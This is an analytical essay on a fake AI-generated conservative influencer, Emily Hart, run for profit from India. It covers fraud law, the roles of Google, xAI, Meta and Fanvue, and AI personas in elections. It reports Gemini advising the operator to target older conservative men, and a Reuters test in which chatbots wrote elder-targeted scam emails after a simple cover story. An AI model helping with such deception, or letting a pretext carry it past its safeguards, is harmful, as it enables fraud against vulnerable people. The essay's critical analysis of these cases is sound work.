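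The Supreme Court said in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or is capable of influencing, the decision of the person it is addressed to. The Court added that prosecutors don't need to show that a victim relied on the lie. Two or three satisfied subscribers would therefore not clear Sam, though a jury might find them persuasive. The opinion also cites an older definition, under which a fact can be material because the speaker knows that this particular listener thinks it important, as Sam would know if a man wrote to ask whether Hart was real.

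A lie is harder to treat as fraud when it draws in a customer without misdescribing the goods. *United States v. Takhalov* (2016) involved Miami Beach nightclubs that paid women to pose as tourists and lead men inside to buy drinks. A federal appeals court overturned fraud convictions because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that hiding the women's arrangement with the clubs was not enough, on its own, to convict. The court reasoned that a lie counts as fraud only if it concerns the bargain itself, such as the price or quality of what is for sale. A man who gets the drink he ordered at the agreed price does not have a fraud claim just because the woman hid that the club was paying her.

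Sam could make the same argument about his T-shirts, because buyers got a shirt with a joke about Democrats, and the joke was the same whoever sold it. He could also try it with the explicit pictures, since subscribers did receive pictures. The argument is much weaker for tips and private messages, because those customers were paying for Emily Hart herself, while the men in Miami were paying for vodka.

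*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) also weakened the *Takhalov* defence. A painting contractor had won public work in Philadelphia by lying about its use of a disadvantaged business as a supplier. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions and held that prosecutors need not prove intent to cause the customer a financial loss. Sam therefore could not defend himself simply by showing that his pictures were worth the money. He would have to argue that Hart's existence made no important difference to his customers.

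The remaining element is intent, and here the order of events matters most. Suppose a man watches a reel, follows the link to Fanvue, pays $10 to subscribe, gets Sam's message that Hart is artificial, and then tips $20. Sam would have a good defence for the $20, because it is hard to defraud someone you have just told the truth, even if you didn't say who was writing the messages. But the man paid the $10 while he still believed Hart was a real nurse, as Sam intended. Telling him afterwards doesn't undo that, although it does suggest that Sam wasn't trying to get as much as possible out of the lie. The case for fraud would be weak if he had read on the page that Hart was artificial before he subscribed. If Sam never told him, or waited until he had tipped several times, the boast about people who "fall for it" would start to look like an admission of intent.

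The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, would have an easier case because it doesn't have to prove intent. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. Sam had taken Gemini's advice to target conservatives, especially older men, so the FTC would consider how a reasonable older conservative man would understand Hart's profile.

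Late disclosure also protects a seller less under these rules. In *Resort Car Rental System v. FTC* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a business breaks the law if it uses deception to make first contact with a customer, even if the customer learns the truth before signing a contract. Hart's unlabelled Instagram account was that first contact. So even if Sam had told every subscriber the truth before taking payment, he could still have had a problem with the FTC, though probably a smaller one.

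The FTC has taken action over fake dating profiles before. In 2014 it settled with JDI Dating, a company based in England, whose dating sites used fake profiles to send flirtatious messages to people with free accounts, who then had to pay before they could reply. The company had marked the fakes with a small "VC", for "Virtual Cupid", which the FTC thought users were unlikely to notice or understand. Two years later the FTC settled with the owners of Ashley Madison, a site for married people seeking affairs, partly over fake female profiles. Those sites were selling a chance to meet someone, which a fake profile can't provide, whereas Sam sold pictures and conversation on Fanvue and provided both. But the JDI case shows that a disclosure people won't see gives a business little protection, and that the FTC can act against businesses based abroad.

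Indian law is in some ways the closest fit. Under section 318 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that took effect in 2024, a person cheats by deceiving someone and dishonestly inducing them to hand over property. Dishonestly concealing facts counts as deception. Section 319 covers cheating while pretending to be someone else, expressly including an imaginary person. The Information Technology Act has a similar offence for doing this with a computer, punishable by up to three years in prison.

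The deception must have induced the victim to pay, so a subscriber who didn't care whether Hart existed was probably not cheated. This gives Sam's "they didn't care" argument more weight in India than under the American wire fraud statute, which doesn't require reliance. But Indian courts look for dishonest intent at the time of the inducement. If Sam meant a man to subscribe believing Hart was real, confessing the next day would not excuse that payment. An Indian prosecutor might skip the cheating charge, because the same Act makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit material online, whether or not anyone was deceived.

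### Chatters and love letters

The nearest modern precedent is a proposed class action over hired chatters, which OnlyFans subscribers brought in a federal court in California in July 2024 against the site's parent company and several agencies that manage creators. The subscribers alleged that they had paid for direct contact with particular women but had been writing to paid impersonators. They also complained that their privacy was violated because strangers had read their intimate messages and seen the pictures they sent. The privacy complaint applies to Sam even if the complaint about impersonation fails, because a man who doesn't care whether Hart is real may still care a great deal who is watching his videos.

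Sam's position is worse than the agencies' in one respect, because their clients exist and posed for the pictures. It is better in another, because OnlyFans bans synthetic personas and its users therefore have more reason than Fanvue's to expect a real woman.

An older case is even more like Sam's. In the 1980s an Illinois man, Donald Lowry, ran the Church of Love, which sent thousands of lonely men affectionate letters from invented women and asked them for money. At his trial in 1988, some of the men defended him and said the letters had helped them. The jury still convicted him of mail fraud, which has nearly the same elements as wire fraud. Lowry had gone further than Sam, since his letters sought donations for the women and for a rural retreat, and he didn't tell the men that the women were made up. But the case shows that a defendant can be convicted of fraud even when some customers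 say they benefited.

I would not conclude from this that anyone is likely to prosecute Sam.

The sums are small, Emily's creator lives abroad, the public doesn't know his name, and no report quotes a subscriber who wants his money back. Going by the creator's account, the hardest payment to defend is each customer's first subscription fee, which may have been only a few dollars. The later tips are much easier to defend if he really did tell people that Emily was AI-generated before they sent them.

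### The actresses

Besides Hart's customers, two actresses may have a complaint. By Dickson's account, Sam used a picture of Sydney Sweeney to help create Hart and also took inspiration from Jennifer Lawrence. None of the coverage mentions permission from either actress. Sam then made and sold explicit images of Hart, which makes his use of the actresses' looks more serious.

Whether it was unlawful to use real photographs to make Hart's images depends largely on whether people could recognise anyone in them. Several American states, including New York and California, let people sue over the commercial use of their likeness without consent, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish realistic AI-made intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. An image made from someone's photograph isn't necessarily recognisable as that person. Dickson knew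 about Sweeney's picture, yet on KQED she said Hart looked a little like Lawrence.

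## The view that AI companies and platforms share the blame

Sam told the lies, but four companies supplied nearly everything else he needed. Google provided the pictures and marketing advice, xAI the explicit images, Meta the audience, and Fanvue the automated replies and a way to collect money. *Synthetic Influence and Real Profits* (Vissamsetti, 2026), written for the Indian online safety organisation CyberPeace, argues that social media companies enforce their AI disclosure rules unevenly and profit from the engagement that fake people attract. The AI companies also had rules against much of what Sam did, so a similar complaint applies to them.

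How much blame each company deserves depends largely on what it could have known. What Google could have known depends on a conversation, and the public has seen only a few lines of it.

### Google

Sam had already decided to sell AI-generated pictures of a woman in a bikini when he asked Gemini for help, The Independent reports. Gemini's answer recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche" and called it a "cheat code". The reason in the transcript was that conservatives, especially older American men, often have more disposable income and are more loyal. Sam told KQED that the idea of giving the woman a personality, so that people would feel connected to her and buy things, also came from Gemini.

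This looks bad for Google because its chatbot picked out older men with money to spend, and Sam then took money from such men while pretending to be someone else. But nothing in the published lines from Gemini suggests deceiving anyone. The Daily Beast wrote that Gemini had advised him to try to "swindle" conservatives, though "swindle" was the publication's own word. Dickson, who like Sam thought conservatives were gullible, made a point of telling KQED that Gemini did not explicitly describe them that way.

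Google's spokesperson said that Gemini had only answered a question about reaching a political audience, and that it is designed not to convey particular beliefs. Neither point addresses the complaint that Gemini helped a stranger make money by deceiving older men, though the second would be a good answer to a complaint that it favours conservatives. The Daily Beast also reports that the spokesperson disputed Sam's claim about loyal customers with money to spend, but the statement it prints contains no such denial, and the line was in the transcript that WIRED reviewed.

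Whether Gemini helped with a deception depends on what Sam typed. The published lines show that he wanted to make money, but not whether he said customers would think the woman was real. Some AI influencers are openly artificial, and someone planning one would need the same advice about niches and spending power. A human marketing consultant could ethically give that advice. If Sam had written that customers must never find out the woman was artificial, a consultant who kept advising him would be helping him cheat them, and Gemini's answer would be much harder to defend.

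It is unclear whether Sam or Gemini first thought of targeting conservatives. The Independent reports that Sam gave Gemini some options and it picked one, while Moneywise reports that the options came from Gemini. Both outlets were retelling WIRED's article. Google's statement describes a user who already had a political audience in mind, which fits The Independent's version slightly better. Dickson's recollection on KQED, in which Gemini urges Sam to make a MAGA girl, is closer to Moneywise's. WIRED could probably settle the question by publishing more of the transcript.

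Sam appears to have broken Google's rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from generating or distributing sexually explicit content or content that facilitates scams or other deceptive actions. It also bars them from deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created something AI generated. Sam may never have made that exact claim, but he posted the pictures as if they were photographs of a living nurse, which is much the same. The ban on impersonation fits him less well, because it protects individuals "living or dead" and Hart was not a real person.

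Those rules apply to users. Google's separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* covers what Gemini itself should avoid producing, and it has no heading for scams or deception. Its headings cover child safety, dangerous activities, violence, harmful factual errors, harassment and explicit sexual material. A critic could stretch "dangerous activities" to include Sam's scheme, but Google's examples are things like self-harm, buying illegal drugs and building weapons. The current guidelines therefore don't clearly rule out advice that would help Sam break the rules for users, though they are undated and may have been different in January.

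Google explains on a help page about its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it notifies users when it confirms a violation and may take further steps if they repeat it. No report mentions a notice to Sam. He still calls himself "a Gemini guy" in the KQED episode, released almost four months after WIRED exposed him.

### What happens when a user admits to a dishonest purpose

In 2025, Reuters reporters working with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, asked six chatbots, including Gemini and Grok, to write fraudulent emails aimed at older people. Most refused when the request made the intent to defraud clear, but all six wrote the emails after mild persuasion or a simple cover story, such as that the reporter was writing a novel about scammers. Gemini also recommended sending them on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., when retired people are more likely to be free.

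Reuters and Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked. Five of the emails drew clicks. Meta AI wrote two of these, Grok two and Anthropic's Claude one. Nine emails are too few to judge reliably which chatbot is the most dangerous. The test also included no emails written by people, so it shows that chatbot-written scams can work on older people, but not that they work better than a competent swindler's.

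Heiding had made that comparison in an earlier experiment with 101 people. Personalised phishing emails that AI produced without human help got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12 per cent. The AI emails also took much less effort to produce than the experts' emails. AI helped Sam in roughly the same way. He could probably have thought of a conservative pin-up himself, but he needed AI to make pictures of her from his parents' house.

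AI-powered scams involve far larger sums than Sam's few thousand dollars. *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions; here's why it could get worse* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that older adults are hit hardest. The Reuters test is only a partial guide to Sam's case, partly because the companies have since released newer models, but mainly because the reporters had to persuade the chatbots to help after admitting what they wanted. Sam may not have had to persuade Gemini of anything, because a question about which audience to choose sounds innocent. Training a chatbot to refuse people who announce a fraud would not stop someone who doesn't mention it. It might help more if the chatbot asked whether customers would know that the woman was artificial, although Sam could have lied about that too.

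### xAI

KQED notes that Gemini's block on explicit images can be bypassed, but Sam wanted as little work as possible, so he used Grok. xAI had deliberately made this easy. In July 2025 it released a version of its image and video generator with a "spicy" mode, which removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films. xAI's terms of service also warn that the system may generate "sexual situations".

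Emily Hart was an imaginary adult, so Sam was using Grok more or less as Musk intended. Grok's actual limits were looser than Musk described. *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, published by the research group AI Forensics on 20 January 2026, found that people could still generate full nudity and sexual acts on Grok's own website and app, even though xAI had tightened the version built into Musk's social network, X. Sam hasn't said which version he used.

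xAI's written rules were stricter than Grok itself. In a policy that took effect in January 2025, xAI (2025) told users not to scam anyone, not to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and not to mislead people about the nature and source of images. It is unclear whether xAI had revised this policy by the time Sam started. "Likenesses of persons" most naturally refers to real people, since otherwise the policy would forbid what Musk says Grok should allow. If so, that rule would apply to Hart only if viewers could recognise Sydney Sweeney or another real woman in her.

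xAI's policy also told users to disclose their use of AI. Sam says he did this on Fanvue, where he sold the images he made with Grok, though perhaps only after people had paid. The pictures he posted on Instagram without disclosure came from Google's image generator. So he may have come closer to obeying xAI's rules than Google's, even though Google's products are much more restrictive.

xAI was in serious trouble over Grok that same month, but for a different reason. People were using it to undress real women and children in photographs. AI Forensics had collected 20,000 images that Grok generated on X around the New Year, and about half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. xAI first restricted the image tools on X to paying users. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service, Fortune (2026)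 reported on 9 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation three days later.

On 14 January, the company said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the measures as a response to a global backlash over the undressing of real people. Around the same date, AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent. These measures would not have stopped Sam from making explicit pictures of a woman who didn't exist.

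The rules have since become more detailed. In a version dated 14 August 2026, SpaceXSI (2026), as the company now calls itself in the policy, bans users from undressing real people, creating fake accounts and misrepresenting identities. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, first captured the ban on undressing on 12 July. The policy still has no rule specifically about explicit images of fictional adults. Someone who repeated Sam's scheme today would break the rule on fake accounts, but probably wouldn't break any rule by making the pictures.

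No coverage quotes xAI on Emily Hart. When Fortune asked the company about the January scandal, it got an automated message dismissing the "legacy media" as liars. xAI could have made the more considered argument that an explicit picture of an invented adult doesn't deceive anyone by itself. Sam deceived people by presenting Hart as a real nurse, on sites that xAI didn't run. This defence is reasonable on fraud but weaker on the likeness of the two actresses, because a company that lets people generate explicit images has to expect that some will start from a real woman's face.

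### Meta

Meta could see more of what Sam was doing than Google or xAI could. It had the finished posts, the captions, the replies and the link to Fanvue. Unless Sam hid his location, Meta could also see that someone in India was logging in to the account of a nurse who supposedly lived in New York.

In February, the month of the ban, Meta said in a statement quoted by The Independent that people who post "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" that they have made or altered digitally must disclose it, and that it may penalise those who don't. Meta also adds an "AI info" label when it detects that something was made with an AI tool. The Daily Beast wrote that Instagram should have labelled Hart's posts but didn't because its enforcement was lax.

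This is clearly right for the clips in which Hart talks to the camera, since they had both realistic video and realistic audio. It is less clear for the rest, because Sam mostly used still images, which the quoted rule doesn't mention. He turned some of them into reels by adding music. A reel is technically a video, but the rule may have been written with moving people in mind. If Sam didn't have to label the stills, labeling them was left to Meta's detection software, which evidently missed them.

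Meta isn't alone in finding AI-generated content hard to detect. Fast Company Middle East describes the penalties for undisclosed AI content as existing almost entirely on paper, because the best image generators no longer make obvious mistakes and even automated systems struggle to recognise their output without a watermark. That makes the missing labels easier to excuse, but it doesn't explain why Meta would rely so heavily on people like Sam to label themselves, when disclosure could drive away the followers they were trying to attract.

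Political content gets little extra scrutiny unless someone pays to promote it. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose their use of AI but leaves ordinary posts to outside fact-checkers, according to *Post-truth and beyond* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by ISPR. That may overstate the protection for Americans, because Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes that users write and rate. Fact-checkers would also have had few factual claims to check, since most of Hart's captions were opinions or jokes and the main falsehood was that she was a real person.

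Meta eventually removed the Instagram account. Vissamsetti thinks the delay shows that Meta either has weak detection or acts only after the damage is done. But the account started slowly, and Meta may have banned it within days or weeks of it becoming popular. That isn't especially slow for a site with billions of users, and Jessica Foster's far bigger account lasted longer.

The Facebook page is much harder to excuse. Meta banned Hart's Instagram account as fraudulent in February, but a Facebook page with the same name and the same woman stayed up for at least seven more weeks. It disappeared within about two days of WIRED's article. Sam may have deleted it himself, but the timing suggests that Meta acted because of the publicity. Either way, Meta could have found the page without better AI detection, just by searching Facebook for Hart's name.

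Critics also blame the ranking system, which rewarded Sam's replay trick and the angry comments under his captions. "The algorithm loved it," he told WIRED, according to The Daily Wire. Meta sells advertising around whatever holds people's attention, so it had a financial reason to build the system that way and no obvious reason to check whether Hart was real before promoting her. The system also promotes real women in bikinis and real people with provocative opinions. Changing it to ignore replays or angry comments would affect them too, while enforcing the ban on fake people would not.

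Sam claimed that an AI-generated Nazi woman would "break all the records" on Instagram, and Meta told WIRED that it flags and removes Nazi content. That may be true, but Hart posted ordinary partisan material, which Meta allows. The problem was that she wasn't a real person, and Meta's only reported comment to WIRED didn't address that.

### Fanvue and OnlyFans

Fanvue had less reason than the others to be surprised, because selling access to AI-generated women is an accepted part of its business. In another investigation of AI influencers, Indicator again found that nearly all had a Fanvue profile.

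Fanvue also profited more directly than Google, xAI or Meta. If Sam received $3,000 at the introductory rate, Fanvue kept about $530 of what his customers paid. Google and xAI may have charged him for their software, and Meta may have shown advertisements to his followers, but no report suggests that any of the three took a share of those payments.

Fanvue allows AI personas only if they are labeled. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the platform marks such models as "generated or enhanced". No report says whether Hart's page had this label. Even if it did, the wording could also describe a real woman who used AI to smooth her skin, and a hopeful customer could easily read it that way.

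Customers can't learn from a label about pictures that the replies are automated, or that a student in India can read their messages. Fanvue runs identity checks, so if Sam passed with his own documents, the company knew that a young Indian man was running the supposed American nurse's account. Publishing his name would be unreasonable, since many real women who sell such pictures depend on anonymity. But Fanvue could have told customers that Hart was entirely fictional and that the replies might come from software or from whoever ran the page.

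OnlyFans is stricter, ISPR reports: every account must belong to a verified human adult, and any AI-generated content must resemble that person and carry an AI tag. Hart could not have met this condition, because Sam would have had to verify a woman who looked like her. But ISPR also describes accounts that broke the rule and still made money on OnlyFans, and says many people who run fake influencers are moving to Fanvue because its rules are looser.

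The OnlyFans rule also covers only part of the deception. It is meant to guarantee that the woman in the pictures exists, but not that she writes the messages, since the site allows AI tools for managing them and many creators hire chatters. A customer can be more confident that the pictures show a real woman on OnlyFans than on Fanvue, but neither site's rules are much help in telling him who reads his messages about personal matters such as his marriage. Fanvue could argue that allowing AI women openly and labeling them is more honest than banning them and letting some in by accident. That argument depends on customers seeing and understanding the label, and nobody has published evidence that Hart's customers did. None of the coverage includes a comment from Fanvue about Emily Hart.

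### The defence that the lies were Sam's own

All four companies could also reply that they offer general-purpose services and that Sam chose to misuse them by passing Hart off as a real woman. Millions of people ask chatbots for marketing advice, generate pictures of people who don't exist and post swimsuit photographs without cheating anyone.

American regulators have recently argued over this defence. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The majority said Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. Two of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented, partly because the tool also had honest uses and the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a fake review written with it. The order became final that December. A year later, with Ferguson now chairman,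 the FTC set it aside, weeks before Sam created Emily Hart.

The dissenters' argument is quite a good defense of Google, unless the transcript turns out to show that Sam explained the deception. For a similar reason, it also defends xAI on the question of fraud. It is a weaker defense of Fanvue, which ran the page where the payments took place and supplied some of the conversation. It is weaker still for Meta after it banned Hart from Instagram in February, because Meta could no longer say it didn't know about her.

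Each company's share of the blame also depends on how easily Sam could have done without it. He already had the blonde military woman to copy, so he would probably have found his audience without Gemini's advice. He could have replaced Grok with another image generator that allows nudity. Fanvue would have been harder to replace because many adult subscription sites ban synthetic personas, according to KQED.

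Instagram was probably the hardest service for Sam to do without. After the ban in February, he could still use Gemini and Grok and still had a Facebook page, but no report suggests that Emily Hart found another audience of the same size. He was tired of her by then and may not have tried. Even so, Instagram had done the most to make her popular and could most easily stop her.

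## The view that accounts like this endanger elections

Other critics worry about the people who saw Emily Hart's posts without paying Sam. The account posted opinions on abortion, guns and deportation to thousands of people who couldn't see who ran it. Sam wanted money for travel and protein powder, but a government or a political campaign could use the same method for an influence operation, an organised effort to shift political opinion through accounts that hide who runs them.

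Joan Donovan, a Boston University researcher, made this argument about Jessica Foster a month before WIRED exposed Hart. In a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, she said the biggest risk is that someone turns the grift into information warfare, using anonymous accounts as a "bot army" to spread propaganda, disinformation or wartime talking points. She also said it isn't known whether selling feet pictures is the Foster account's final purpose. An account could be used this way even if its present owner has no political aims, because followers come for the woman and most will probably stay if the owner starts posting something else or sells the account.

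At least one large account seems to have changed in roughly this way. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) describes a self-styled blog about Philippine culture, with over 200,000 followers, whose posts now favour China and discuss divisive American issues. Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, could not tell whether someone had hijacked the blog or its original owner had sold it or otherwise lost control. The blog isn't an AI influencer, but its history suggests that an audience built for one purpose can later be used for another.

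The co-directors of Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab have issued a milder warning. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff told The New York Times that people should expect AI-generated political influencers before the midterms, and that the content might be designed to be especially engaging to them. Daniel Schiff told the news agency AFP that the people behind many of these accounts want to make money and use politics "as a means rather than an end", according to The Star's *Fervent and fake*.

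The two statements are compatible, because someone who only wants money can still spread propaganda. Daniel Schiff argues in *AI images of people* that such pictures "feel true" to many people. Experts quoted there think that sexualised images of women in camouflage can help idealise Trump even among viewers who know the women are fake. If so, it matters less whether the person posting the images believes their message.

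### Jessica Foster

Jessica Foster, a fictional American soldier, drew a much larger following than Hart. Her first video appeared on Thanksgiving 2025, with a caption asking for comments from straight men who liked army girls. Within four months, and with little more than 50 photographs and videos, she had over a million followers, about 67 times the highest figure Sam has claimed for Hart.

A follower who believed Foster's pictures would have been wrong about public events as well as about her. Hart's pictures showed her fishing and at the shooting range, but Foster's showed her walking across a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran, meeting Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky, and holding the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a group that researches deepfakes, thinks this closeness to power set her apart from the countless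 other beautiful women online, real and unreal.

The pictures were carelessly made. They showed Foster giving a speech at a "Border of Peace Conference", apparently a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace, and her insignia variously identified her as a staff sergeant, a graduate of Ranger school or a one-star general. The US Army found no record of her. Her posts still drew more than 100,000 comments. Some people pointed out that she was AI-generated, but many others praised her looks or cheered her on.

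Her account made money much as Hart's did. The operator first sent followers to OnlyFans, which removed her page for breaking its ban on synthetic women. The operator then moved her to Fanvue, where her page included a promise to reply to every message and a request for patience because "i am not a robot". The page received more than 10,000 likes within days, but likes are free and the number of paying subscribers is unknown.

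The operator's identity is also unknown. Nobody answered the Post's questions, but after the newspaper asked, the account posted a new picture of Foster aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Fanvue declined to share information about the page. It runs identity checks, though, so it probably knows who collects the money, and the secrecy that worries Donovan is less complete than it looks. A state that wanted to stay hidden would take a risk by opening a Fanvue page, which is one reason to think Foster's operator was working for personal profit. No report has produced evidence of a government behind the account.

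AFP reports that an AI-generated soldier who posed with Trump, almost certainly Foster, had nearly a million Instagram followers before her account was suspended, which is close to the Post's figure. More importantly, many of those followers may have been unable to vote in the United States. One of her most loyal admirers was a Brazilian transport official who, from a verified account, liked most of her photographs and told her she was beautiful.

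### The 304 TikTok accounts

Hart and Foster were each a single character with her own following. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation by Tiffany Hsu, describes something closer to Donovan's bot army. In January 2026, the Times began tracking AI-generated TikTok posts that promoted MAGA, and it found at least 304 accounts sharing them. None of the accounts it reviewed disclosed the use of AI.

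The figure of 304 is a minimum, and it refers to accounts rather than people. Some of the accounts had already disappeared when the article came out. The Times searched for this material rather than sampling TikTok at random, so its count doesn't measure how common such accounts are or how often an ordinary user would see one. GRAIL found another dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson, an analyst at Alethea, found nine on YouTube. Alethea sells protection against online threats, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the company acknowledges in its statement on the investigation that some of this content is only "noise".

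The best evidence that people ran the accounts in groups is how much the accounts repeated each other. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all said that anyone who supported Trump had just made a friend. All three videos had the same caption, with the same missing space: "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!" At least 13 accounts used the same ungrammatical biography. The same characters, including a woman in a wheelchair and a blonde in braids on a farm, appeared on several accounts, and some of the accounts followed one another.

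This makes it very likely that some clusters had a single operator or bought their videos from the same supplier. It doesn't show that one organisation ran all 304, because spammers also copy whatever already works, as Sam copied the blonde military woman.

The accounts had a modest reach by TikTok's standards. Several had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Researchers thought that many commenters believed the avatars were real, but also that bots may have inflated the numbers. One account reached far beyond its more than 51,000 TikTok followers when Trump reposted one of its videos on Truth Social, his social network. In the video, a platinum blonde avatar made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor.

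The videos were cheap to produce. Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of Doublespeed, which runs large numbers of synthetic influencers from banks of smartphones, estimated that each post cost between $1 and $3. One account that the Times followed from early February had published 37 videos, which would have cost $37 to $111. If all 304 accounts had published as many, the total would be about 11,200 videos, at a cost of $11,000 to $34,000. A foreign ministry could easily afford that, but so could a small marketing company, so the cost is little help in identifying who was responsible.

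Lakhani also said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached Doublespeed for political work. He said the company turned them down but that many competitors accept such contracts. He has an interest in making his industry seem in demand, but if he is right, some political customers already want to buy what Donovan fears.

### Who was behind them

TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that they belonged to spammers looking for engagement and said it was removing them. The Republican National Committee denied any involvement. The experts the Times consulted said it was hard to tell a hired content farm from a foreign operation or an experiment.

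TikTok had data the experts lacked, such as the devices and locations people logged in from. But it had a reason to prefer the less alarming answer, and the article quotes no technical evidence for TikTok's conclusion.

The posts give some support to TikTok's position. Many begged for followers, with lines such as "follow me first if like my live", and none of those the Times quotes asked anyone to vote in a particular race. One account changed the same avatar's appearance six times in 37 videos, turning her hair blonde and her eyes blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff thought small changes like these might be attempts to reach particular audiences, but a spammer testing which face gets the most views would make them too.

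Stilted English such as "presidont" and "sharing you the truth" suggests that at least some of the operators were foreign. The avatar that Trump reposted also had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts on 15 January but an American one the next day. This doesn't show that a government was paying the operators, since Sam was also foreign and no government was paying him.

The spam explanation is weakest on how the TikTok accounts would have made money. Foster had a Fanvue page, and AFP found a pro-Trump avatar on Instagram whose profile led to a shop selling MAGA artwork for up to $500. The Times describes nothing similar on the TikTok accounts. Their operators may have been hoping for payments from TikTok or gifts during livestreams, or planning to sell the accounts once they had grown. If they planned to sell, Donovan's worry could still apply to whoever bought the accounts, even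 if TikTok is right about the operators.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that educates people about AI, thinks the danger is the number of accounts. Hundreds of apparently ordinary people saying the same thing can give viewers a false impression of what most people think. This could happen even if no single avatar were convincing or popular, so the modest follower counts don't fully answer his concern. But the same viewer would have to see many of the accounts, and only TikTok knows how many people did.

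### Known influence operations

Some operators have used stolen or invented faces for plainly political purposes, though their identities are often unclear. In 2024, CNN and the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, found more than 16 accounts on X that promoted Trump with stolen pictures of European influencers, according to OECD's *Deepfake Influencer Photos Fuel Pro-Trump Misinformation Campaign on X*. In early 2026, hundreds of AI-generated videos showed Iranian women soldiers and pilots cheering on their country's forces, although Iran bans women from combat.

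Investigators have been more definite about some later cases. According to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published the stories. The invented journalists did not need a million followers, because appearing in those outlets gave them credibility.

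The closest known link between a state and characters like Hart is a set of four accounts with a history in Spamouflage, a long-running campaign with likely links to China. Just before the midterms, Graphika reported that these accounts were now amplifying MAGA-styled personas. Amplifying a persona is different from creating one, and the personas may not all have been AI-generated. But this is a small version of what Donovan described, in which a propaganda network exploits characters that appeal to Trump's supporters.

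Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" and said that Spamouflage is famously bad at imitating real Americans. This is less reassuring about Spamouflage's successors, because Sam, with a chatbot's help, imitated an American well enough to attract many messages.

Russia's reported efforts before the midterms relied more on real people's identities than on invented ones. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) covers a campaign of fake celebrity videos against Democrats. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes other videos that misused ordinary people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*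 (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found bots inflating the view counts of posts like these. A fake video's high view count may therefore come from bots rather than people.

### Why Hart herself probably changed very little

Creative Bloq's *Could the Emily Hart AI hoax change the internet forever?* calls the account "purely a grift", and nothing in Sam's interviews suggests otherwise. He was selling subscriptions and had no candidate to promote. Instagram also banned Hart in February, about nine months before the election. Her admirers mostly seem to have supported Trump already, which is why Sam chose them.

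Hart probably had little effect on elections. Suppose that she had 15,000 followers, that all of them could vote in the United States, and that she got one in a hundred to cast a Republican vote they would not otherwise have cast. Those generous assumptions produce 150 votes nationwide. On the same assumptions, Foster's million followers would produce 10,000 votes, or about 23 for each of the 435 U.S. House districts, which would change the result only in an extremely close race.

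The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and people who fear these accounts might reasonably think it is too low. Experiments give some idea of how AI can affect people's opinions, although none of those described below tested a character like Hart.

### What the experiments found

The largest effects come from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the first study, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and about 13 for the AI systems.

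The AI systems won by supplying more information than a person could type, and debating skill doesn't seem to explain their advantage. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. Hart's captions were a line or two long and contained jokes rather than facts, so they had almost none of the information that made the AI systems in the experiment persuasive.

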